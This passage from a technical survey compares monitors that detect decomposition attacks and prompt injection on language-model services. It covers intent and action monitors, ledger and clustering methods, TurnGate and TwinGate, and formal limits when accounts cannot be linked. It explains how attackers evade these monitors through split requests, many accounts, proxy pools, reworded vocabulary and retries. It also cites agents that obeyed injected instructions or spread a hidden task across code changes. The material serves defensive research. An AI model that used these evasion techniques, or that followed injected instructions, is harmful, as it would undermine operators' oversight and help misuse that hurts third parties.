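The interval scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds beforehand on separate benign transcripts, the share of timely flags with Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

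### Requests or actions

On decomposition, judging the agent's current action instead of the overall intent reduced Gemma's AUC by only 0.008 and raised the share of timely flags from 16.6% to 43.3%. On prompt injection, the intent monitor had an AUC of 0.521, little better than guessing, while the action monitor had an AUC of 0.985, with 94.9% of its first flags in the window.

The design of the injection test explains most of this. Every injection transcript contains the harmful instruction, and in the benign ones the agent ignores it, so a monitor that scores how harmful the conversation sounds encounters the same instruction in both groups. Chen and colleagues designed their prompts for decomposition, where the harmful intent comes from the user, not for detecting whether an agent had obeyed an email. For an agent that reads outside material, an action monitor is clearly the better choice.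 A chat service without tools has fewer actions to judge, so it is usually better to check its answers.

Action monitors do not fully separate what an agent does from what it has been asked to do. Pramod and colleagues tested them on the copies in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. With most judging models, the action monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The intent monitor usually scored the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

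Under the benchmark's rules these are false positives, because the agent did no harm. An operator might still want a reviewer to look at the conversation, since the user tried to get harmful help, so blocking and review could use different thresholds.

### How much to reread

If a monitor rereads the whole history at every message, the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. For *N* messages of *ℓ* tokens each, it reads *ℓ* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 tokens, compared with *ℓ* × *N* for a monitor that reads only the newest message. A monitor can instead keep a short summary and update it. The table assumes 50 tokens per message and a 200-token summary, and leaves out the monitor's instructions.

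| What the monitor reads at each message | 30 messages | 300 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Newest message | 1,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
| Summary and newest message | 7,500 tokens | 75,000 tokens |
| Full history | 23,250 tokens | 2,257,500 tokens |

Caching removes much of the rereading, as it does for exchange classifiers, and judging only the agent's messages also reduces it. The model has to rewrite the summary, and generated tokens usually cost more than tokens it reads. The summary can also omit a detail that only becomes important twenty messages later.

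Delay depends largely on how much the monitor writes before it gives a verdict. Pramod and colleagues allowed 30 tokens for Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt and 600 for the version with step-by-step reasoning. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, writing would take up to 0.3 seconds per check with the simplest prompt and up to six seconds with the reasoning version, and an agent may need dozens of checks. The reasoning nearly doubled the share of timely flags with Gemma but slightly reduced it with Qwen, so the delay is hard to justify without testing the model in question.

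Using a smaller model is a safer way to cut costs. With the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the intent monitor still had an AUC of 0.941 on decomposition, and the action monitor 0.901. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that sequential monitors work well on inexpensive models. On injection, though, the action monitor's AUC fell from 0.984 with the 27-billion-parameter version to 0.814 with the smallest one.

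Monitors can also fail without any error message. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning before giving a score, so the software recorded the lowest value. The simplest prompt had an AUC of 0.500 with these settings and 0.967 after the researchers turned reasoning off. The failure also reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10. Counting distinct scores is a useful routine check because it needs no labelled examples.

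### Unrelated requests in between

Chen and colleagues found that placing unrelated benign requests between the harmful ones makes an attack harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues repeated this, inserting a benign request into each gap between harmful ones half the time. With Gemma as the judge, recall fell by one to five percentage points for every monitor, and AUC changed by no more than 0.012.

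The loss is small, but the test also added little padding. A typical attack in the data has seven requests, with six gaps between them, and the test added three benign requests on average. The transcripts were also short. Gemma wrote about 1,800 tokens per transcript with insertions and about 1,400 without, so a monitor could easily process the whole conversation.

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of agents carrying out a bank-transfer task. They measured the "suspicion gap", the average score of malicious transcripts minus that of benign ones. Beyond 30,000 tokens the gap turned negative for standard monitors, meaning they gave benign transcripts higher suspicion scores on average, a reversal that changing the threshold for flagging transcripts does not do much to fix.

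Yang's team studied one task with artificial additions, so the 30,000-token figure may not hold elsewhere. But agents that work for hours easily produce transcripts that long, and the AUC of 0.95 on decomposition comes from transcripts about a twentieth of that length.

### Keeping the record and judging it separately

To handle long records, Yang and colleagues propose a monitor that divides the work into two stages. It keeps a ledger, a compact record of what has happened, and bases its judgement on that ledger.

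Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to user requests. They use one prompt to turn each request into a neutral entry listing an operation, its objects and its effect, without judging safety. They use a separate prompt to estimate, from the entries alone, whether they add up to a harmful task. The robot builder's battery question might become "calculate capacity; battery, 12-volt load; two hours of power". This removes padding and persuasive wording, but also any careless phrase that would have revealed the purpose.

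Converting requests to entries did not seem to hide what kind of help people wanted. When Sun and colleagues compared requests from decomposition attacks with ordinary background requests, the ledger monitor had an AUC of 0.989, and a monitor that judged earlier requests directly had 0.982. This comparison tests only whether a monitor recognises the subject of a request, not the sender's intentions.

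The quote-selecting monitor in Pramod's benchmark also separates the two jobs. It needs two calls for every check, one to select at least five passages that bear on how suspicious the agent is and another to judge them with only the user's first message as context. With Gemma it had the highest share of timely flags, but with Qwen the two full-history action monitors did better. Separating the jobs therefore had no consistent advantage on short transcripts.

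Another two-part monitor, tested by Pramod and colleagues, failed outright. One role read the untrusted text and summarised it for a second role, which gave the verdict. About a quarter of benign decomposition transcripts got the highest possible score, mostly because the summary had biased the second role towards a suspicious verdict. Quotes or neutral entries probably carry less of this risk than a summary that already interprets the events.

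The evidence for separate records is better when harm builds up slowly. Pramod and colleagues cite *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control* by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it, while giving monitors more history was not enough.

### Judging an answer before the user gets it

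*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor for multi-turn conversations that checks each answer before the user sees it. TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which the answer, combined with what the user has already received, would be enough to enable harmful action.

In the treasure hunt with eight drawers, TurnGate's rule would allow the answers about left or right and upper or lower but withhold the answer about wide or narrow. Someone who asked only one or two of the questions out of curiosity would still get answers.

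By contrast, the response evaluator in *THRD* (2026) judges an answer after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. *THRD* justifies this delay by arguing that a single answer rarely completes the harm in a gradual attack. That is reasonable for the first two questions about the drawers, but by the time the evaluator judges the third answer, the player already knows where the prize is.

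Shen's team built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset to train and test TurnGate. It contains attacks that branch into different continuations, benign conversations that closely resemble them, and a label for the earliest turn that would enable harm. These benign conversations make it a more demanding test than DecomposedHarm's ordinary tasks. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors, refused few benign requests, and worked on subjects, attack methods and models other than those it was trained for.

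Stopping at the last possible moment refuses fewer honest users, but it leaves the attacker with every answer given before then. In the treasure hunt, those answers are enough for an even chance of opening the right drawer. The right moment also depends on what the user already knows. A player who has heard elsewhere that the drawer is wide needs only two answers, and the rule would allow both. For very serious harms, a service should therefore stop earlier and accept more mistaken refusals.

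### Long projects and new conversations

Benign conversations that look like attacks are the hardest cases for all these monitors. An administrator who moves an office to a new email system may export a staff list, create accounts, reset passwords and send everyone a link. Whether this is routine work or a break-in depends on the administrator's authority, which may not be clear from the conversation. The 10% false-positive limit in Pramod's benchmark applies to ordinary tasks, so a builder can't use it to estimate how often a monitor would stop such an administrator.

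Longer conversations make this worse, because one high score is enough to flag a whole conversation. Suppose each message in a benign conversation has a 0.3% chance of crossing the threshold. If the chances were independent, a monitor would flag 8.6% of conversations with 30 messages and 59.4% of those with 300. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because real scores depend on overlapping history. Even so, a threshold set on short chats is likely to be too strict for a week-long project.

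The benchmark's transcripts are also fixed, and no attacker in them changes tactics after being blocked. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences under attack, found that a monitor tracking the cumulative conversation flagged 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of conversations without a successful attack.

A user can also start a new conversation, which leaves a monitor limited to one transcript with no history to read. Comparing conversations from many accounts, as Brown and colleagues do, requires a way to decide which ones belong together. Sun and colleagues tested adapted versions of the sequential and ledger monitors without a reliable link between an attacker's requests, and allowed them to block at most 1% of matched controls. The sequential version let attackers complete 97.6% of tasks, and the ledger version stopped none.

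## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The attackers' software kept the overall plan outside the service and gave Claude one technical task at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

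Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. At the peak, the company counted thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Brown and colleagues describe this as piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The investigation worked, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of accounts or the signals that linked them.

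The campaign was probably easier to detect than a careful decomposition attack. Claude carried out much of the intrusion itself, so the service had records of the actions as well as the questions. An attacker who asks seven questions in a month and does the rest of the work elsewhere leaves no burst of traffic and no record of the outcome.

The method has spread since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same method among every class of attacker the company investigated, including people working alone. Brown and colleagues also cite 2025 threat reports from OpenAI and Google as disclosures of misuse split across many sessions or accounts.

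### What connects one account to another

The largest documented cases of splitting involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Some developers do this covertly with a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not stand out for a busy developer. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis and looked harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

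Anthropic connected the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors. These signals can link two requests that have no wording in common, though they give little information about what a request is for.

Linking requests works less well when an account doesn't correspond to one customer. Proxy services resell access through large pools of accounts. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, an attacker used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks, so the attacker's requests appeared under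 a legitimate customer's account.

A person can have many accounts, and requests from many people can come through the same account. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

Copying a model takes millions of exchanges, which leaves a lot of repetition to find, but a decomposed goal may take only seven requests, each worded differently. Researchers have proposed finding such requests from their content, using online clustering, retrieval by purpose, or a system called TwinGate.

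### Clustering requests as they arrive

All three methods use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results gives a similarity score. The score is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built groups requests from all users as they arrive.

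1. A standard monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the same text into a vector.
3. The system compares this vector with the centroid, or average vector, of each existing cluster. If the nearest centroid is similar enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious texts, sorted by score and without duplicates.
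5. If the new request has a high score, or its cluster has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious related texts together and decides whether to allow the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least *k* earlier texts score above a minimum. Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 1.5, and the minimum is 0.4. If three texts from different accounts score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, their total of 1.55 triggers the closer check, although none of the texts would be alarming alone.

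Comparing each new request with cluster centroids keeps the work manageable. With 27,200 stored conversations in 500 clusters, a new request needs 500 comparisons instead of 27,200. Comparing every pair of stored conversations would take about 370 million comparisons.

### What clustering achieved

Brown and colleagues hid distributed attacks on cybersecurity exercises among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They compared their monitor with a standard one that used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but read one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any request in it, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

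| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, clustering halved the false positives that came with catching 85% of attacks. It also detected attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. But this measure counts a missed attack at its full length, and the standard monitor missed more attacks, with a recall of 68.3% in that comparison against 85.0% for clustering. Some of the 30% improvement therefore comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

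Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The task also gets harder, with false positives at about 85% recall rising from around 3% of benign conversations at the lower traffic level to 4.30% at the higher one. Because these rates differ, the figures in the table don't show how quickly the advantage narrows.

Real services have far more than 100 benign conversations for every distributed attack. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. For comparison, Anthropic based a study of computer misuse on 832 accounts it had banned over a year. The 1.47% rate is also about 29 times the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's final exchange classifier flagged live traffic, although the two systems look for different things.

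The delay was small for about 99% of requests, which needed only the standard score and the comparison with centroids. The rest took longer because the language model had to read the related texts. As in a cascade, the extra delay may reveal which requests looked suspicious.

Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters. They also found that ambiguous texts stayed in memory too long and caused false positives.

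In the tests, the monitor unexpectedly also caught people who tried variations of an ordinary bypass from different accounts, because the earlier variations were still in its clusters. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Longer histories within one conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. These results are some evidence that a stateful monitor can detect probing.

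### Searching by purpose instead of wording

Clustering works when the parts of an attack resemble one another, but the robot builder's questions hardly do. A question about 12-volt batteries is closest to other battery questions, mostly from campers, and much further from the builder's question about distance sensors.

Liao and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to place requests close together when they serve the same task. Their system stores earlier requests, retrieves the *K* nearest to each new one, and gives the whole group to a language model, which infers the likely task and judges whether it is harmful.

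They started with MiniLM, a small encoder with 22 million parameters. In training, they took two requests from the same decomposed task as a matching pair and used requests from other tasks as mismatches. For a request *a* and its partner *b*, the basic form of the training loss is

−ln( e^(*s*(*a*,*b*)/*τ*) / Σₓ e^(*s*(*a*,*x*)/*τ*) ),

where *s* is similarity, *τ* sets how sharply differences count, and the sum covers *b* and all the mismatches. Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and the battery question has a similarity of 0.6 to the builder's sensor question, 0.7 to a camper's question and 0.2 to a recipe. The loss is 1.32. If training changes these similarities to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.008. The encoder thus learns which subjects tend to appear in the same project.

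The researchers tested retrieval on DecomposedHarm tasks kept out of training. They used each request as a search query and measured what share of its task's other parts appeared among the ten nearest results, a measure called Recall@10. When another model had reworded the requests, the new encoder scored 0.649, which means finding about four of six other parts. The best rival, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, scored 0.588, and the original MiniLM scored 0.530.

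After the system retrieves related requests, a judge model must decide whether they belong to a harmful task. With five retrieved requests and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the judge, the system recognised 74.1% of the requests that came from harmful tasks. With five requests known to belong to the same task, it recognised 76.8%, so better retrieval would have helped this judge very little. A larger judge had a lower recall of 58.5% because it was less likely to call a task harmful.

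A harder test placed the requests among 50,000 real ones from WildChat. The nearest result belonged to the same task in 95.7% of searches. Adding the parts of 24 competing tasks reduced this share to 91.0%, and adding five similar requests per search that had other purposes reduced it to 77.2%.

The average overstates how well the method works on harmful tasks, which are the ones it is meant to find. With both additions in place, the five encoders tested found a correct nearest result for 88.0% to 95.7% of requests from benign tasks but only 51.3% to 62.2% of requests from harmful ones.

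Liao and colleagues conclude that similar requests cause more trouble than volume itself. On a large service, high volume also brings many similar requests. A random sample of 50,000 requests may contain few about 12-volt batteries, but a month of traffic on a popular service will contain many.

### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no reliable information about who sent a request. The system receives one mixed stream of text and uses two encoders. One keeps its original training and compares the literal meaning of requests, while the other is trained to compare their purposes.

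For each new request, TwinGate first looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict. Otherwise it looks for the earlier request with the closest purpose and blocks the new request if the similarity is above a threshold. It then stores both vectors and the verdict. No language model reads the related requests as a group, so one close match in purpose is enough to block the new one.

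Because of this rule, the training pulls together only the parts of harmful tasks, and uses benign requests as examples to keep away from those parts. If it also pulled together the parts of benign projects, a hobbyist's second question would land close to the first and TwinGate would block it. Liao's encoder can group both kinds of task because a judge reads the results afterwards.

The researchers also included each complete harmful goal in training. If the goal is within distance *r* of two of its parts, those parts are at most 2*r* apart. This connects parts with no obvious relation, such as a motor and a sensor. The test did not include the complete goals.

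The data contain about 3.62 million instructions, including 8,681 harmful goals split by three language models. In the test, TwinGate caught over 76% of the harmful goals and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On a smaller set, requiring more matches before a block gave these results:

| Earlier matches required | Recall | Average position of the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
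| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When TwinGate required one match, the attackers it caught had already received an average of 1.65 answers. The first part of a new goal normally gets through because the history doesn't contain anything related yet.

A goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any part of it, even the last, so high recall doesn't guarantee that the attacker fails. Sun, Li and colleagues also ran live attacks, in which an automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and about 9% with it. When the attacker had a full copy of the encoder and adapted to TwinGate, it succeeded no more than 18% of the time. TwinGate stores failed attempts too, which makes later attempts at the same goal easier to recognise.

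These results are strong, but they come from the system's own developers. The benign requests came from general instruction collections and did not include matched controls. An independent test by Sun, Zhao and colleagues included such controls, and adapted versions of these monitors failed it.

The 0.2% figure is also not directly comparable with Brown's false-positive rates, because it is measured per request rather than per conversation. If a benign project takes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being blocked, 3.9% of such projects will be blocked at least once.

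### When strangers' requests form a plan

| | Online clustering | Retrieval by purpose | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Centroids and suspicious texts | Texts of earlier requests | Two vectors and a verdict per request |
| What it assumes about identity | It can tell sessions apart but need not know who is behind them | None in the tests; the operator decides whose requests go into the bank | None |
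| What leads to a block | A language model finds a harmful pattern | A language model infers a harmful task | One earlier request with a similar purpose |
| Main cause of false blocks | Many people do similar, slightly suspicious work | Retrieved requests combine into a task that nobody has | An accidental match in a large history |

In the robot example, the questions from the camper, the gate owner and the person fitting a parking aid together make a complete robot plan, although none of the three is building a robot. A monitor that groups their requests could block whoever asks last.

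Such accidental plans can greatly outnumber real ones. If 100 strangers ask each of the three questions on the same day, there are a million (100 × 100 × 100) ways to choose one request of each kind. A single builder adds one set that belongs together. Grouping by content is therefore useful mainly when at least some of the parts are rare.

Retrieval is another source of error, because a search for the five nearest requests always returns five, even if none is related. The judge then has to infer a likely task from requests that may have no task in common. Liao and colleagues warn that this could block benign users, and they present their method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a finished defence.

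TwinGate would probably flag more benign requests as its history of stored requests grows. The developers measured its 0.2% false-positive rate on about a tenth of their data, or roughly 360,000 instructions. Suppose a benign request has a one in 200 million chance of accidentally matching any particular stored request. The chance of at least one match is then 0.2% with 400,000 stored requests, 3% with 6 million, and 95% with 600 million. This calculation treats matches as independent, which real ones are not, and ignores TwinGate's check for repeated requests, which prevents some of them. Even so, an operator with a long history would probably need a stricter threshold and would then miss more attacks.

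Repeating earlier verdicts keeps TwinGate consistent, but it can spread one mistake to many unrelated users. If campers have already asked the battery question and received answers, the robot builder gets one too. If TwinGate wrongly blocks the first camper, it also blocks the next one who asks nearly the same question.

Online clustering is better protected against accidental matches, because it requires several suspicious texts, which a language model then reads. It is still likely to have trouble with groups that do similar work for good reasons. Thousands of students may attempt the same public security exercise, and their sessions would look much like one coordinated operation. Brown and colleagues treated such exercises as forbidden for their experiment but don't suggest that a real service should refuse them.

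Simply putting everyone's requests into one history works badly. Sun, Li and colleagues tested a sequential monitor on their mixed stream, and it flagged more than 10% of benign requests.

An operator can reduce these errors by combining content with account evidence. Two related requests are much better evidence if the accounts that sent them share a payment card. When content is the only link, sending the requests to a reviewer is safer for honest users than refusing the latest one, but the system will usually have answered before the reviewer reads them.

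### The privacy cost of a long memory

Every method in this section keeps information about many people to find a few attackers. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems an operator would have to solve. Their bank holds the text of past requests, which can include medical questions or a company's unpublished code. Online clustering holds fewer texts because each cluster keeps only suspicious ones. Some of these are false positives, and the judge reads them alongside other people's requests.

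TwinGate needs to store only vectors, which are less revealing than text but not anonymous. Anyone with the encoder can compare a stored vector with the vectors of known sentences and learn roughly what the request was about. Leaving out account data also makes it harder to delete one person's entries or to explain a block, because nothing in the store connects a vector with its sender.

A retention period also limits how far back a monitor can look. Sun, Li and colleagues could search up to 6 million requests quickly on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, which covers 100 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. They extended the period by merging similar old entries, and detection was almost as good with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. At the same rate, a month's traffic is about 2.6 billion requests, and a quarter of that would fill 108 such processors for each of TwinGate's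 two databases. Cheaper storage would reduce the cost, but the monitor would still hold the same amount of data about users.

An operator could keep records longer only for the areas with the gravest harms. A month of requests about dangerous pathogens is much smaller and more relevant than a month of all traffic. However, the harmless-looking parts of a decomposed goal may fall outside those areas, which makes them hard to detect.

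Investigations can also expose the data of people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed requests from their own customers to Claude, apparently without telling those customers. Across the distillation campaigns, the relayed conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users. Anthropic could describe this only because it had records of the conversations.

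An attacker can send different parts of a task to different companies, so no provider has a complete view. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as signs of a common proxy network, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Searching for related requests across companies would detect more, but the companies would have to pool their customers' requests or vectors, which is much more intrusive than exchanging a list of suspicious addresses.

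Restricting access to logs protects users but makes it hard for outside researchers, such as Liao and colleagues, to assess the monitors. A company can partly solve this problem by running a monitor in a shadow deployment, letting a few authorised reviewers check a sample of the flagged groups, and publishing only the totals. The useful totals are how many groups the monitor flagged, how many combined unrelated people, and how much history the monitor needed to find the real ones.

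## How far protection can go when accounts cannot be linked

Every method of linking requests relies on something they share, such as a payment card, a burst of traffic or a purpose that an encoder can detect. A careful attacker may leave no such link. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection is still possible in that case, first mathematically for an ideal monitor and then by testing ten policies.

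The ideal monitor has the complete history of requests, unlimited computation, the correct group for every request the service can link, and exact information about what each request provides. It lacks only information about which answers end up with the same person. A weaker monitor that works from the same records can't do better, because the ideal monitor could always make the same decisions.

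### Accounts and the people behind them

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, routing or similar data. An access coalition is the person or team that can bring a set of answers together. The service has records of linkable groups but not of coalitions.

An attacker with seven unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over seven linkable groups, and a family that shares an account is one linkable group that may contain several coalitions. Such mismatches occur in practice. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes open-source projects that redistribute free access to language models, with code that picks an available account from a pool, but it does not establish how common the practice is.

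Each harmful task needs several pieces of help, and a coalition succeeds once it has an answer for every piece. Blocking one essential piece is enough to stop the task, but it also blocks the matched controls, which are benign requests for the same piece from people who never collect the rest.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose three accounts with no known connection each ask one of the three robot questions, about the battery, the motor and the sensor. In one case, a single builder controls all three accounts. In the other, they belong to a camper, a gate owner and someone fitting a parking aid. The text, times and account data are the same in both cases.

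Any monitor must then make the same first decision in both worlds, because it has the same information. The two records still match after that decision, so the second and third decisions are also the same. Random choices don't change this, since the same random draws lead to the same decisions. If the monitor allows all three requests, the builder gets the design in the first world and nobody gets it in the second. If it blocks one, it stops the builder in the first world and turns away a stranger in the second.

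A more capable classifier doesn't help when the records are identical, because whatever it computes from them is identical too. Sun and colleagues prove this for summaries, harm scores, embeddings, and the model's activations and draft answer. Their proof does not cover evidence from outside the record, such as a verified identity or reliable information about what someone did with an answer.

Real records will seldom match exactly. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical statistical bound that covers the cases in between. Let TV (total-variation distance) measure how far apart two situations are in the records they produce, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of benign cases it allows, is at most

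1/2 + TV/2.

Recall can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between attackers and honest users. If the TV is 0.2, a monitor that flags 1% of honest users can catch at most 21% of attackers. If the TV is 0, it can catch at most 1%. Xu applies the bound to monitors that look for data leaking between customers, but it holds for any kind of record.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

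Suppose that in one week 100 honest users ask the battery question, 40 ask about torque and 60 ask about sensors. One robot builder also asks each question once, from a new account each time. Blocking the torque question affects the fewest honest users. If nothing distinguishes the builder's request, each of the 41 torque questions is equally likely to be the builder's. To stop the builder for certain, the monitor has to block all 41, including the 40 from honest users. To stop the builder half the time, it has to block 20 honest requests on average.

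For a whole catalogue of tasks, let *D* be the number of matched controls for each task's cheapest piece, added up over all tasks. Let *B* be the number of matched controls that the monitor blocks on average. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can reach is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

Here the attack success rate is the one for the task on which the attacker does best. The proof has three steps.

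1. If a piece has *c* matched controls, blocking the attacker's request for it with probability *p* means blocking *c* × *p* controls on average.
2. The monitor can concentrate on the piece with the fewest controls, *d*. Stopping the task with probability *r* therefore costs at least *d* × *r* controls.
3. If no task may succeed with a probability above *q*, the monitor has to stop each one with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. Adding up the costs gives *B* ≥ *D* × (1 − *q*), so *q* is at least 1 − *B*/*D*.

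A simple but impractical policy reaches this limit, which proves that the limit is exact. The policy selects in advance the piece of each task whose blocking would disrupt legitimate use least, then tosses one weighted coin. With probability *B*/*D* it blocks every request for those pieces, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Using one coin for all tasks matters if the attacker needs only a single success. With two tasks and a fair coin, the attacker completes at least one task 50% of the time, compared with 75% if each task has its own coin.

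Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 91 tasks that need 365 pieces in total. If each piece has one matched control, *D* is 91, and full protection means blocking 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.93%. A service that limits itself to blocking 1% of the controls can block an average of 3.65, which leaves attack success at 96% or more.

The benchmark has 11,393 matched controls, between 10 and 53 for each piece, so *D* is 1,998 and full protection blocks 17.54% of the controls. An operator who wants to stop as many tasks as possible, rather than protect against all of them equally, can start with the tasks that include the pieces honest users request least. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way blocks 2.23% of the controls, about half as many as an even spread would block. Pieces shared between tasks also help the defender, because one block counts toward stopping every task that uses the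 piece. If 80% of the pieces were shared, full protection would block 13.41% of the controls.

### Why regular customers help

The 17.54% figure is based on the assumption that every honest request comes from a new account, as the attacker's do. Many real users keep one account for years, and a monitor can use that.

Suppose all the honest requests for a piece come from one long-standing account, and the monitor blocks the first request for that piece from any group it does not already have on record. This blocks one request from the long-standing account and every request from an attacker who uses a new account each time. Under this assumption, the rule blocks 91 of the 11,393 controls across the 91 tasks, or about 0.80%, and fully protects against an attacker with a single try.

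Neither arrangement is typical, so Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings of the honest requests. With 1% of matched controls blocked, the median attack success rate was 80.24%, and the middle 90% ran from 35.96% to 90.85%. A service with free, instant sign-up would do badly because it probably has many honest newcomers, while one that sells only to companies under contract probably has few and would do better.

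### What retries change

Once the monitor blocks a new account's first request, the account is no longer unfamiliar, so the rule for regular customers stops working as soon as the attacker tries again. To stop an attacker who has *R* tries, the monitor must block all *R* of them, and it must also block honest newcomers who retry with requests that look the same. A fixed limit on blocked requests therefore gives roughly 1/*R* as much protection as it would against a single try.

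Let *β* be the share of matched benign requests that the service is willing to block, and *d* the share it would have to block for full protection against a single try. The lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *β*))).

The term (*R* − 1) × *β* appears because honest users' retries add to the total number of requests. With *R* = 1, the formula reduces to the one for a single attempt. The table uses *β* = 1%. Sun and colleagues report the values 37.09% and 92.10%, and the other values follow from their formula.

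| Tries per piece | Honest users in stable, recognisable groups (*d* = 0.80%) | Every honest user new (*d* = 17.54%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 37.09% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 16 | 92.10% | 99.6% |

Much of this rise comes from counting every blocked request separately. An operator could instead count the honest users who never get an answer, however often they try. If *f* is their share, the limit becomes max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*), which doesn't depend on the number of tries. In the favourable case, a service could in theory stop every attack if it accepted leaving 0.80% of honest users without an answer. A 1% cap on blocked requests is much stricter than it sounds, because at sixteen tries it allows only 0.063% of honest users to be shut out completely.

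Protection is still possible when users can retry, but the system cannot also let wrongly blocked honest users through on a second try, because an attacker whose requests look the same could get through the same way.

### Several pieces, several tries

Retries help an attacker who needs several pieces even more than one who needs a single answer. If piece *i* passes with probability *r*ᵢ on each try, and the attacker has *R* tries for each piece, the chance of getting all of them is the product

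(1 − (1 − *r*₁)ᴿ) × (1 − (1 − *r*₂)ᴿ) × … × (1 − (1 − *r*ₙ)ᴿ).

Each factor is the chance of getting one piece at least once. The second column of the table covers four pieces that each pass 30% of the time. In the third column, one of the four passes only 1% of the time.

| Tries per piece | All four pass at 30% | Three at 30%, one at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
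| 10 | 89.2% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 18.2% |

A filter that stops 99.2% of four-piece attacks in a one-try test would let through nearly half of them if the attacker had five tries at each piece. The increase is this large because the attacker keeps each piece that gets through, much as someone guessing a router's PIN in two halves can keep the first half once it is right. If all four pieces had to pass in the same try, five tries would succeed only 4% of the time.

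The third column shows the benefit of concentrating protection on one piece. An attacker needs every piece, so one that is nearly always blocked limits the chance of completing the whole task. If that piece never passes, the product is zero for any number of tries, but honest users who need it never get it either.

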